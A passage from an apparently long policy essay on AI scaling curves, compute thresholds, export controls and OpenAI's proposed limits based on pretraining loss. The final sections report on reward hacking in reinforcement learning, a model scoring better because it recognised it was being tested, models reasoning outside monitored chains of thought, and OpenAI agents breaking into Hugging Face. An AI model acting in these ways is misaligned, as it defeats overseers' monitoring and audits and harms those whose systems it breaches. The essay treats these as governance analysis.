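The last possibility is that the current family's curve flattens and no other family replaces it. Press reports in late 2024 made this seem plausible. Understanding AI cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI's Orion improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3. Such reports didn't always distinguish between loss falling more slowly than scaling laws predict, test scores rising more slowly, and a new model seeming less impressive to its developers. Only the first would mean that the curve linking loss to compute had bent.

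The newer record is better evidence against a stall. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees OpenAI's published losses as evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining is still improving. The renewed decline in loss doesn't rule out a later plateau, because better algorithms could have hidden weakening returns from compute. But OpenAI's record does show that a pause of more than two years can end.

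Developers could also switch to another method of improving AI. *scaling laws and likely limits to ai* argues that companies want useful systems rather than good results on a particular curve, and compares a possible switch to engineers' move away from processor density as their main measure of progress. Reasoning models, for example, improved greatly while pretraining loss hardly moved. But they built on strong pretrained models, and the gains from reinforcement learning are limited too. A stall in pretraining might therefore take a few years to fully affect what AI can do.

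AI ability could keep improving even if the loss curve flattens. OpenAI expects loss to fall more slowly as it nears its unknown floor, but also expects each small reduction to bring a larger increase in intelligence. If that is right, forecasters who extrapolate total loss would announce a stall too early. If ability stalls too, forecast dates would move later and depend mainly on when someone finds a new method.

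### Laws that count training compute

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the total includes later fine-tuning and modifications, and the law places extra duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold, 机器之心 reports. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. It also lets the European Commission designate models below that threshold and change the threshold.

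Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish said this had already happened, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10^26 FLOP. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left this incident outside regulation.

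Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June. McCandlish expects this tenfold reduction to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes the company trains more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the reduction would offset only about two years of progress.

If algorithmic gains depend on scale, compute limits would last longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes capping training runs at 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, so it also calls for a ban on some algorithmic research. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the cap in a little over four years. If algorithms improved only 1.74-fold a year once compute stopped growing, it would take more than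 eight. Forethought discusses the proposal and concludes that a firm cap would work better than people had thought and that the case for restricting research is weaker.

If the curve breaks, it becomes harder to slow algorithmic progress while letting compute grow. Forethought describes one such proposal, *AI 2040*, which would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Larger runs would make scale-dependent methods more effective and easier to recognise, so researchers would probably find them anyway. Forethought calls this moderate evidence, which is sensible given how much depends on the LSTM experiment and on untested assumptions about reinforcement learning.

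If a new family of algorithms had a steeper scaling curve, a fixed compute threshold would become less reliable, especially at large budgets, where the family's advantage is greatest. Regulators could partly correct for this if developers had to report fitted slopes as well as total compute. A brain-like method trained with 10^24 FLOP or less would fall below all of these thresholds, so the rules tied to them would cover it only where regulators can designate a model for other reasons. If current methods stalled, a fixed threshold would instead cover too many models, because cheaper chips would let more developers pass it with models no more dangerous than existing ones.

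Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework from Anthropic that would cover developers of very large models only if they also had yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Spending is a useful sign of who can run many experiments, even if each final model uses little compute. But the framework would still apply only to developers that train very large models, and a small team with an unusually efficient method would meet neither the size condition nor the financial one. Testing what a model can do avoids this problem, but only if someone knows the model exists.

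### Chip export controls

Export controls limit how much compute a country can buy, so they work best when performance depends steeply on compute. On the transformer curve fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, cutting compute tenfold raises reducible loss by 24 percent. With an exponent of 0.12, it would raise it by 32 percent. An algorithm family with a steeper curve would therefore make the controls more effective once training runs were large enough for it to outperform transformers.

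Sanderson and colleagues expect hardware controls to slow breakthroughs that need a lot of compute, which they consider the most important ones, but not to stop improvements that work at every scale. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they roughly estimate was 11 times as efficient to train as Llama 3.1, although the two models differed in many ways. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A company can train efficiently and still be short of chips, because it can use the compute it saves on one model for more experiments or a larger model.

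If the leading family stalled, export controls would only delay the countries they target. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute would need about 20 months to reach the rival's current level if its own compute grew 4.1-fold a year. If the rival gained almost nothing from extra compute during that time, most of the difference in performance would disappear. If someone instead found a method that needed very little compute, the controls would hardly affect who could use it, and keeping the method secret would matter more than restricting chips.

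These possibilities also affect the argument that the United States should widen its lead before slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies need as large a lead as possible over authoritarian countries to have room to pace development. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. A possible change of method makes it even harder to say how large a lead is enough, because one discovery elsewhere could erase a lead measured in months of ordinary progress.

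### Limits based on loss

OpenAI has proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to go beyond a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code, but doesn't know what they will be.

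Unlike a FLOP threshold, a loss limit automatically accounts for better algorithms, because it applies whether a model reached a loss of 0.70 through more chips, better data or a model family with a steeper scaling curve. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called loss a much better basis than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, includes the comment and also raises the difficulty of comparing losses across companies.

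There may be little time to solve that problem. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. If loss continued to fall at the rate METR fitted for 2026, OpenAI's models would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the slower rate of the preceding years, reaching those levels would take about 17 and 28 months. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* notes that the proposal doesn't settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

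Kaplan values loss as a research tool but opposes using it as the main limit. He argues loss gives a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

He also expects a limit to distort the measurement. Companies could raise their measured loss by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other objectives, or training a text-diffusion model, which doesn't simply predict the next token. None of this would have to harm the final product, and customers wouldn't object because they don't buy models for their pretraining loss. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument, hiding ability on a broad set of tests is harder because a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and an auditor could catch the lie.

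Kaplan's most serious objection is that companies would respond with smaller pretrained models and much heavier reinforcement learning. A mistake in a training task's rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want, and Anthropic runs thousands of these tasks. Kaplan cites automated audits for misaligned behaviour as evidence that stronger pretraining may be safer. The audit scores, where lower is better, fall as model size increases, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

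This evidence is suggestive but weak, because it comes from four models by one company and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which could have improved its score. OpenAI worries about the opposite effect, that better pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan concedes the point and says that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he hopes stronger monitoring models will compensate.

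A limit on loss would be useful for some breaks in the curve and almost irrelevant for others. A developer using a family of algorithms whose loss falls faster with compute would reach the limit sooner, but could still see the loss falling during training and stop. A brain-like system that learned mainly from its own experience might have no comparable loss. If pretraining stalled just above the limit, developers could keep adding ability through reinforcement learning without reaching it.

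Kaplan would use loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and a developer would wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Faisal links the waiting period to a separate proposal by Amodei. Tests of finished models would cover reinforcement learning and unfamiliar methods better than loss does. But developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, whereas they can run the final tests only after the model already has the abilities the tests are meant to find.
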